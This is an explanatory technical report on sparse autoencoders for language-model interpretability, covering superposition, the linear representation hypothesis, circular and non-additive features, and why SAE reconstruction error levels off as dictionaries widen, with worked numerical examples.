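# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as evidence of nonlinear or non-additive features

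## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each vector stands for something a person could name, such as a language or a topic. In practice, the sum never quite matches the original. The remainder might consist of ordinary dictionary vectors that the SAE hasn't learned yet, or of information that the larger network doesn't store as a sum of vectors.

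### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers that represents the state of the computation for one token. Most of the SAEs below work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides public SAEs for Qwen language models, including Qwen3.5-27B, in which an activation has 5,120 numbers.

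A list of n numbers can be treated as an arrow in n-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one. Adding three times a direction to an activation moves it three units in that direction. The dot product of an activation and a direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, measures how far the activation extends along that direction.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, together with a value. For example, the feature "the text is in French" has the value zero on an English sentence and a high value on a French one. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, as properties that humans understand, or as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively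 preferred the last definition.

They were firmer about how features sit in an activation. On their picture each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and a token on which the features have values f₁, f₂ and so on gets the activation

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks work this way. A case from the Qwen Team gives some idea of why people believe it. A Qwen3 model, prompted in English, began to mix Chinese into its answer. One direction the SAE had learned, which tracks Chinese text, was highly active. When the team suppressed it during generation, the Chinese went away and the English answer stayed.

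### More features than dimensions

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. When feature directions are perpendicular, changing one feature doesn't change the dot products for the others. But a language model plausibly tracks many more properties than it has dimensions. In superposition, the network uses more feature directions than dimensions, so some of them overlap.

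For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The features are read back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting any negative result to zero, an operation known as ReLU.

| Values of the three features | Activation | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
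| 2, 2, 0 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when no other feature is present. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel and none is recovered. The scheme is therefore very good if the features are rare, but worthless if they are usually present together. If each feature is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000.

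Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to make this trade-off. They trained networks to reconstruct five features of unequal importance from two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features than the plane, since the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

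Superposition makes a network's state hard to read. Individual coordinates mix many features, so looking at them one by one reveals little, and nobody knows the feature directions in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions from a large sample of activations, without labels. It has two halves:

f = σ(Ex + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = Df + c  (decoder)

The encoder matrix E turns the activation x into one score per dictionary entry, b is a list of constants, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by the direction of its entry, a column of D, then sums the results and adds a constant vector c to give the reconstruction x̂. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the dictionary entries latents, to distinguish them from features. A latent is something the SAE has learned, and whether it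 matches a feature, which is something the network represents, is an empirical question.

Two choices of σ (confusingly, its general name is "activation function") dominate current work:

- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps every score above a threshold, which it learns separately for each latent, and sets the others to zero.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss of the form

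‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f),

where the first term is the squared length of the difference between activation and reconstruction, and S charges a price λ for using latents. For JumpReLU, S counts the active latents. TopK needs no such term, because k already caps the count. The two aims pull against each other. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the work that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, note that for a given training method and dictionary size one typically cannot make the decomposition sparser without making it less faithful.

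An SAE's size is described by its width, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active on one activation. Qwen-Scope's SAEs have about 80,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active, for activations of 5,120 numbers. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, ranges from about 16,000 latents to a million. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, it includes every doubling of width in that range, which makes those layers useful for studying how errors change with scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the project to Gemma 3, with a similar range of widths and target L0s from 10 to 150. The widest SAE in this report, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

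### One activation, rebuilt from two latents

In this example, a network has three-dimensional activations, and its SAE has four latents and k = 2. The constants b and c are zero, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. both start training with matched directions, but the encoding and decoding directions then drift apart. The activation is x = (3.8, 3.4, 2). Latent 1 tracks French text, and latent 2 tracks quotation marks.

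| Latent | Direction | Score | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.68 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The reconstruction error is the activation minus the reconstruction:

(3.8, 3.4, 2) − (3, 4, 2) = (0.8, −0.6, 0).

Its squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 would have given the same answer.

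With a third active latent, the SAE could have reconstructed x exactly from the same dictionary, using values of 4.25, 3.67 and 2.08 on latents 1, 2 and 4. This is unsurprising, because any three directions that don't lie in one plane can reconstruct any point in three dimensions. Gao and colleagues make the same point about real SAEs: reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation. It is also trivial with an infinitely wide dictionary, which could hold a separate latent for every activation and reconstruct each one perfectly without revealing any structure. A low error is therefore interesting only if the SAE achieves it with few active latents and a dictionary of reasonable size.

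The error vector depends partly on what the network stored and partly on the sparsity coefficient λ, which the researcher chooses. Under the JumpReLU loss, the two-latent version has a loss of 1 + 2λ and the exact one has a loss of 3λ, so adding the third latent lowers the loss only if λ is below 1.

Older SAEs have a further source of error, which is that they shrink the latents' values. They use plain ReLU and penalise the *sum* of those values (an L1 penalty), whereas JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents. In the example, latent 1 would take the value v that minimises (5 − v)² + λv, which is v = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the value for French would be 4.8 instead of 5. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for moving to TopK.

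### Measuring what remains

An error of length 1 is small if activations are spread over hundreds of units and large if they all sit within two units of each other. The usual measure therefore divides by that spread. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. The denominator is the error of a lazy competitor that ignores the input and always answers with the mean. R², the fraction of variance explained, is 1 − FVU.

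Suppose the mean in the example is (1.8, 1.4, 1). The activation differs from it by (2, 2, 1), which has squared length 9. The squared error is 1, so FVU for this activation alone is 1/9, or 0.11, and R² is 0.89. For a dataset, FVU is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance from the mean. If a second activation has a squared error of 2 and a squared distance of 11 from the mean, FVU for the pair is (1 + 2)/(9 + 11) = 0.15.

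Because FVU weights directions by their variance, one direction with very large variance can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a few unusually large values in a language model's activations can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reproduces almost perfectly. If that direction carries a share w of the variance, the reported FVU understates the FVU on everything else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The dominant direction's share is smaller in the Gemma 2 models, at 78% for the 2B version and 70% for the 9B version, which gives factors of roughly 4.5 and 3.3. FVUs are hard to compare across models without knowing this share.

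FVU also doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the network. To test that, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Predicting one vector from another

Much of the evidence about the remainder comes from a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the activation. It predicts each coordinate of the error vector as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. With n coordinates in each vector, there are n × n weights and n constants, chosen to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true error vectors over a dataset. R² is calculated as before, but with the error vector as the target. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024),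 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compute it for each coordinate on held-out activations and average over coordinates. They need held-out data because a regression with thousands of weights per coordinate can overfit a small sample.

An activation x determines its SAE error, which is x minus the SAE's reconstruction of x. The regression therefore tests whether weighted sums of x's entries are enough to predict that error.

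When latents 1 and 2 are the active pair, the error is a linear function of the activation x: its coordinates are 0.64x₁ − 0.48x₂, −0.48x₁ + 0.36x₂ and zero. For the activation above, the first two are 2.43 − 1.63 = 0.8 and −1.82 + 1.22 = −0.6. Among activations that share the same active latents, an SAE of this kind amounts to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, so its error is a linear function of x whatever the activations contain. The regression can fall short only because different activations switch on different latents, while the regression uses the same weights for all of them.

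A latent's threshold alone can make SAE error impossible to predict linearly, even when the underlying feature is an ordinary direction. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the feature takes the values 0, 0.8 and 1.6 equally often. The SAE reconstructs 0 and 1.6 correctly but replaces 0.8 with 0, so its errors are 0, 0.8 and 0. The best straight line for predicting these errors from the feature's value is flat, so R² is zero.

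### What the remainder could be

Engels and colleagues call the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". Wider dictionaries reduce it, but the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues level off above zero, so a shortage of latents does not explain all of it.

The error (0.8, −0.6, 0) from the worked example could arise in four ways. The network may have a fifth feature with exactly that direction, present here at a value of 1, for which the dictionary has no latent. The SAE may instead have learned the direction for French slightly wrong, in which case tilting it by 11 degrees, to (0.745, 0.667, 0), and raising its value to 5.1 would remove the error. The error may also be noise, with no feature behind it. Finally, the network may add this vector only when French and quotation marks occur together. The activation would then not be a sum of one contribution per feature, and a dictionary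 of fixed directions for the separate features could not capture it at any width. All four explanations fit this one activation equally well, so distinguishing them requires examining how the error varies over many activations.

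## What would make a feature nonlinear or non-additive

The word "linear" covers several claims about how networks store information, and a feature can fail one of them while satisfying the others. If a network added a vector only when French and quotation marks occurred together, its features would no longer combine as a simple sum. Days of the week laid out in a circle also look nonlinear, but they violate a different claim.

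### Addition, scaling and dimension

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, returned to its definition of a linear representation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and called it confusing, because it mixes the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now keeps the word "linear" for the mathematical claim, which has two parts:

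- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

If faintly French text contributes (0.6, 0.8, 0), text that is twice as French should contribute (1.2, 1.6, 0). A network that swung the vector round to a new direction as the French got stronger would violate scaling, even if the vector still added to everything else. (Onion representations, which some small recurrent networks learn, are awkward here for a different reason: the length of a vector marks a token's position in a sequence.)

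A one-dimensional feature takes one number to describe, and its vectors all lie on one line. A two-dimensional feature takes two numbers, and its vectors spread over a plane. It can still add to other features and scale in intensity. In that case, each of its points lies on a ray from zero, or from a constant offset. Moving outward along the ray makes the feature more intense, and its meaning changes only if the angle does.

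Olah thinks that whether features are multidimensional matters much less than whether addition and scaling hold. In his view, most interpretability methods could work for multidimensional features after small changes. If addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to start over and rethink even how to read a network's weights. He presented these ideas in informal notes and was "not at all confident" that the definitions would last.

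### Some features or all of them

Claims that features are linear also differ in how many features they cover. Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), splits the linear representation hypothesis in two. In the weak form, "some or many" of the features that networks use are directions, which he calls atoms; in the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

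Successes like the Chinese-text direction in Qwen3 support the weak form, that some features are directions. They give much less support to the strong form, because an SAE can only return directions, and even a long list of them doesn't show what the method missed. A single counterexample would refute the claim that all features are directions, but not the claim that the vast majority are, and no counterexample could refute the weak form.

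An atom is a single direction, so Smith's strong hypothesis requires features to be one-dimensional, which Olah's definition does not. A network made entirely of two-dimensional features that add and scale would fit Olah's definition but refute Smith's strong hypothesis.

The strong form also affects how much people think SAEs miss. Olah reports that an SAE with 13 million latents found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the language model Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. He infers that at least a hundred times more features remain, most of them very rare. Smith objects that this only follows if every piece of knowledge has its own direction. A chess-playing network might always move knights legally because of many small circuits and heuristics, without any part of its state representing the rule. Such knowledge would be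 in the weights and needn't appear in any activation, so it needn't contribute to SAE error.

Smith also treats interpretability as separate from linearity. A network could have a dedicated direction for something like a loop counter, and a person looking at the texts that activate it might not understand what it represents. An unintelligible latent is therefore not evidence of nonlinearity.

### Writing features in and reading them out

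The sum of feature vectors describes how a network writes features into an activation, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers can read them back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate writing features from reading them. They use z for the list of feature values and f for the activation, which was x in the previous section.

- Linear representation: f = Az. Each column of the matrix A is one feature's vector, so this is the familiar sum in matrix form.
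- Linear accessibility: Bᵀf ≈ z. Each column of B is a probe, a vector whose dot product with the activation gives the value of one feature to within a small error ε.

In their example, "cat" has the vector (0.5, 0.87) and "happy" has (1, 0), which are 60 degrees apart. A text with cat at 3 and happy at 2 has the activation 3 × (0.5, 0.87) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3.5, 2.6). Taking dot products with the features' own vectors gives 4 for cat and 3.5 for happy, because each result also includes half of the other feature's value. Using the probes (0, 1.15) for cat and (1, −0.58) for happy instead gives the correct values, 3 and 2, up to rounding. This works because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. The two feature vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

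In an SAE, the encoder holds the probes and the decoder holds the feature vectors, so a feature's probe and vector can come to point in different directions during training without either being wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that a network could have every feature's vector nearly parallel to every other's and nearly perpendicular to its own probe, but this requires long vectors. If feature vectors and probes all have length close to one and the readings are accurate, each feature's vector and probe point in roughly the same direction, and different features are nearly perpendicular.

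With more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can recover every feature exactly, as the three directions from the previous section show. The vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) add up to zero, so a linear probe that outputs 1 for the first must have outputs for the other two that sum to −1. When the features had values 2, 2 and 0, the activation was (1, 1.73), and dot products followed by ReLU returned 1, 1 and 0.

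A more sophisticated decoder can recover the correct feature values by choosing the list with the smallest sum. If feature values are never negative, the lists that produce (1, 1.73) are exactly those of the form 2 + t, 2 + t, t, with t at least zero, so the smallest sum gives 2, 2, 0. The activation is a sum of fixed vectors, so linear representation holds and only linear accessibility fails.

### What linear reading costs

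This kind of search comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. If a network has m features and at most k are active at once, classical results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them as a sum and recover their values exactly with a nonlinear decoder. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs considerably more dimensions. About k² log m suffice, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on the permitted error. Ten times as many active features therefore need roughly ten times the dimensions with nonlinear decoding and nearly a hundred times with linear decoding. In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension.

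The k² comes from interference between features. Suppose feature values lie between −1 and 1. A probe for one feature also picks up some of every other active feature, but if each overlap is below ε/k, the total interference from k features is at most ε. Random directions have overlaps that small once the dimension reaches about (k/ε)² log m.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that if there are too few dimensions, some probe must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text that contains exactly those k features shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

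The theorem requires a small error on every combination of k features, including very unlucky ones, but a network trained to do well on average needn't meet that standard. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts this with a looser definition that requires only a small expected error after a ReLU. For random feature directions of length one and feature values around 1, typical interference is about √(k/d) in d dimensions, or about 0.1 for 50 active features in the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3.5-27B. The theorem's bounds are therefore a poor guide to how many features a real model holds.

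Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe barely changes the lower bound, even if the probe only has to detect whether a feature is present. The encoder of a JumpReLU SAE consists of probes of this type. A network could therefore store every feature as a direction, as the strong hypothesis requires, and the SAE could still read some of them incorrectly, leaving a reconstruction error.

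The theorem shows that this is possible, but it gives no example of a real language model doing it. Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect features to be linearly accessible in practice. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step, while a feature that takes a search to recover would need more computation. Training a powerful decoder to recover a feature would not be enough to show that the model represents it, because the decoder might compute the feature itself. Given an activation that stores the numbers 17 and 24, a decoder might learn to output 408 by multiplying them, whether or not the network ever did.

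### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known candidates for nonlinear features in language models are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and do the same for the months. (Engels also led the work on dark matter.)

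A pair of coordinates might be one two-dimensional feature or two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as breeds of dog might be. A circle can't be split in either way. However the axes are turned, knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other to at most two values. Real activations don't fit these definitions so neatly, so the team scored how close each candidate came to splitting.

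They looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents that had similar directions, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. They had already picked out these groups by eye, so the ranking mainly tests whether the score works.

To test whether models *use* the circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations, and equivalent prompts for the twelve months.

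| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but scores about as well as guessing. In the other two models, the team moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the plane carried most of the information the models used about the starting day or month. The plane from SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it changed the gap between the scores of the old and new answers to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted specifically to the task (lower means a bigger effect).

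The circle also includes points between the seven days. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" is.

Circular features violate the claim that features are one-dimensional. A day at angle θ and radius r contributes r cos θ · d₁ + r sin θ · d₂, which is a weighted sum of two fixed vectors, so f = Az still holds with r cos θ and r sin θ as the feature values, and probes can read both. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum over features but lets each feature occupy a small subspace instead of a line.

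Scaling seems to hold too, though the evidence is weak. The team found that the reconstructed points vary in intensity as well as angle, so their shape is closer to a cone than to a circle. Olah's rays would produce a cone, but an SAE builds its reconstructions from positive multiples of fixed directions, and those form cones anyway.

How accessible a feature is depends on whether one wants to separate cases with a threshold or read a value with small error. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. The dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and below zero for the rest, so a threshold at 0.8 picks out Tuesday every time. But no weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant is close to 1 on Tuesday and close to 0 on every other day, and even the best one is off by 0.4 on at least one day. *Mathematical Models of Computation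 in Superposition* distinguishes these two standards and shows that later layers can't readily build on features that meet only the threshold standard.

An SAE can reconstruct the seven days of the week exactly without representing the circle they lie on. It needs seven latents, one per day, with a single latent active for each day. Only in-between cases such as "very late on Monday" require a second latent or leave an error. A circular feature may thus produce very little SAE error. Engels and colleagues started their search for circles from SAE latents, so they could only find features that SAEs already reconstruct reasonably well. They found few interpretable examples beyond calendar terms, and they don't know whether that reflects the models or the method.

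### A vector for a combination

The possibility at the end of the previous section is a more serious problem for the linear picture. For example, the French feature could have the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the quotation mark feature (0, 0, 1), and the network could add 0.1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) times the product of the two features' values.

| French | Quotation marks | Sum of separate contributions | Activation |
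|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| 5 | 2 | (3, 4, 2) | (3.8, 3.4, 2) |

Composition as addition fails for these two features, and so does f = Az. The first two rows determine the two fixed vectors, and the third row is inconsistent with them, so no choice of vectors fits all three rows.

A linear probe can still read both features exactly, because the extra vector is perpendicular to both feature vectors and the dot products for the last row are still 5 and 2. This is the opposite of the compressed-sensing case, in which the features added up but linear probes couldn't read them. A successful linear probe is therefore no evidence that features combine by addition, though researchers often cite such probes in support of the linear representation hypothesis.

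Adding feature vectors together can lose information about how the things they represent are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The vectors for the things in this scene have the same sum when the capybara is perched on the duck. To represent which animal is on top, a network has to do more than add these vectors. It could, for example, multiply one animal's vector by a matrix, combine the two vectors in a tensor, or use references between tokens.

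In the matrix version, the network adds the duck's vector to M times the capybara's vector. This looks non-additive if the feature is "capybara", because its contribution depends on where the capybara is in the scene. But if we treat "capybara underneath" as the feature, it has a fixed vector that adds like any other.

### Renaming the combination

A defender of the strong hypothesis can do the same with French and quotation marks by treating their product as a third feature, "French quotation". This feature has the value 10 in the last row of the table and the vector 0.1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0). The activation is then a sum of three contributions, and f = Az holds again. The formal definition permits this because Garg and colleagues allow any function of the text to be a feature.

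Treating an interaction as its own feature is sometimes justified. The model might use "French quotation" as a concept, with later layers reading it along its own direction. Removing that one vector would then change how the model handles French quotations without changing how it handles French or quotation marks on their own. But any interaction can be given its own feature, including those that the network never treats as a unit. In the limit, each activation gets its own feature, as in the infinitely wide dictionary in the previous section, and the hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

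The most obvious drawback of learning combinations is the number of features. Smith imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes as six separate atoms. An SAE with latents to spare might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 possible pairs. Each pair also occurs less often than either of its members, so an SAE has fewer examples to learn it from.

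Giving every pair of features its own vector also reduces sparsity. If 50 features are active, their pairs add another 1,225. Under the k² rule for linear decoding, going from 50 active features to 1,275 multiplies the required dimensions by about 650. A network could have room for vectors for some combinations, but hardly for all of them.

The longer list also explains less. In a 2023 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah describes a "local" code with one neuron for each pair of shape and colour. A dictionary like this has no entry for a green triangle until someone adds it, whereas separate entries for green and triangle already cover it. Olah also points out that codes that compose, as the separate colour and shape entries do, generalise differently from codes that don't.

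Finally, the renamed feature can't vary independently, because its value is always the product of the other two, and f = Az leaves out whatever enforces that. This matters when someone intervenes on the model. Adding the French vector at strength 5 to quoted English text changes the activation from (0, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 2), while real quoted French has the activation (3.8, 3.4, 2). One could instead treat French, quotation marks and their product as a single three-dimensional feature, which makes the dependence explicit, but the feature is then no longer one-dimensional.

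A wide enough SAE can represent an interaction between features as a feature of its own, for example by devoting a latent to French quotations. Error that the interaction caused in a narrower dictionary then disappears. Error can therefore shrink as the dictionary widens even if the features don't add, so the strong hypothesis can be tested only with a limit on the number of features it may use.

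## Reconstruction error that larger autoencoders do not remove

Widening an SAE lowers its reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues' measurements fit a curve that levels off well above zero. They initially expected the error to keep falling towards zero, as it should if a network stores everything as a sum of directions and the SAE merely lacks latents for some of them. Engels and colleagues give this levelling off as their reason for studying the error in its own right.

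### A power law with a constant

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths, each until its error stopped improving, and fitted formulas for the error y at width x. Under a plain power law, y = αxᵝ with β negative, every tenfold increase in width divides the error by the same factor. Adding a constant e, called the irreducible loss or floor, gives y = αxᵝ + e, where only the error above e shrinks as width increases. Adding this constant substantially improved the fit.

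A formula fitted to GPT-4 SAEs predicts the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from both width and k, the number of active latents. Its floor, the error that remains at any width, is about 0.27 × k^(−0.085), which is 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. For an SAE with 16 million latents and k = 32, the formula gives an FVU of 0.30, so the floor makes up about two thirds of the error. Halving the other third would take about 70 times as many latents.

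"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" offers a hypothesis about the floor, though not a full explanation. The hypothesis is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones are harder for an SAE to learn. Noise is the extreme case, so the paper also tests SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors with 768 coordinates, about the size of GPT-2 small's activations. With n latents, the error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with roughly n^(−0.26) on the real activations. Halving the error therefore takes about 14 times as many latents on real activations and over 30 million times as many on noise. If activations contained some noise, its share of the error would look constant at any width that anyone could train. Noise could therefore cause the floor, but the experiment gives no evidence that GPT-4's activations contain any.

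The floor also can't be a true limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary leaves no error at any L0. The real curve must eventually drop below any positive floor, though perhaps only at impractically large widths. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which studies how the scaling law changes from layer to layer, therefore overstates the limit when it describes the floor as "variance no dictionary can capture" at a given L0. Undertraining can also distort the fit. Wider SAEs need more tokens to converge, and Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE for that long. Undertrained SAEs at the wide end would bend the curve upwards and raise the fitted floor.

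### Rare features and "dark matter"

In a short note that Anthropic published in July 2024, Chris Olah proposed the term "dark matter" for features too rare for an SAE to find. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that can make out only the brightest stars, and suggested that much of what it misses could be features for individual memorised facts or passages. Rare features might be the vast majority of all features, and without a breakthrough it might be impossible to find any below a certain frequency. They could all be ordinary directions, so dark matter in Olah's sense is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues later broadened the term to all unexplained variance.

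*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that rare features alone can make reconstruction error fall as a power law in the number of latents. Suppose each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. An SAE with N latents then does best by covering the N most common features, so its error is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a), the error falls as N^(−a). When a is small, the features have a long tail of rare ones and the error falls slowly. At a = 0.07, making the SAE ten times wider removes only 15% of the error.

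A mixture of common and rare features can therefore make the error look as if it levels off above zero. In this made-up example, the error is 2n^(−0.26) + 0.5n^(−0.07), which goes to zero as n grows. The last column gives values from a power law plus a constant, fitted to the first three rows.

| Latents | True error | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| 100 thousand | 0.324 | 0.324 |
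| 1 million | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 10 million | 0.192 | 0.194 |
| 1 trillion | 0.074 | 0.112 |

The fitted curve has a floor of 0.10 and predicts the error at 10 million latents to within about 1%. The true error doesn't drop below that floor until the autoencoder has more than 10 billion latents. Real fits have less data than this. Engels and colleagues also found a floor, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but the Gemma Scope widths at that layer span only a factor of 64, and they assume that the trend continues beyond the widest. The autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 don't go much wider.

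Each floor also applies only to a particular L0. If a token has 100 features and the SAE can use only 60 latents, the reconstruction will miss some features at any practical width, even if all 100 are ordinary directions. The GPT-4 formula suggests that this limit explains only part of the floor, since raising the number of active latents, k, from 32 to 128 lowers the floor by just a ninth. However, the formula only holds when k is small.

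### Features that use up latents

Curved features could slow the decline further. Suppose a feature's vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius one, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. Four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Each latent covers an arc of the circle, and adding latents makes the arcs shorter. Researchers call this tiling. With two latents active at a time, four could reconstruct the circle exactly, and more would only make the code sparser. An SAE trained to be sparse might still tile a common circle with more than four, leaving fewer latents for rarer features.

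To work out when this would happen, Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−b). At the optimum, adding one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever learned feature received it. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a), its number of latents is then proportional to 1/i^((1+a)/(1+b)).

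If b is greater than a, the number of latents given to the i-th most common feature falls slowly with i, and the SAE finds new features in proportion to its width. If b is less than a, that number falls so fast that the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents at any width. The loss then falls as N^(−b), and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

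Nobody knows a or b for real networks. To get a sense of b, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a b of about 0.05, and high-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The weekday circles in language models also vary in distance from the centre, and the team considers this probably the strongest argument against large-scale tiling.

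Their estimate of a is less well supported. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred that a might be 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + a), so these slopes would give negative values of a. They also warn that latent frequencies may not reflect feature frequencies well, since tiling would distort the latent frequencies.

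A more direct check is to look for latents that point in almost the same direction, as they would if many of them tiled one low-dimensional shape. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents that were nearly parallel to another latent, but in the SAE they examined closely, the other latent never fired. In the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had near-duplicates, but these could just be copies, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

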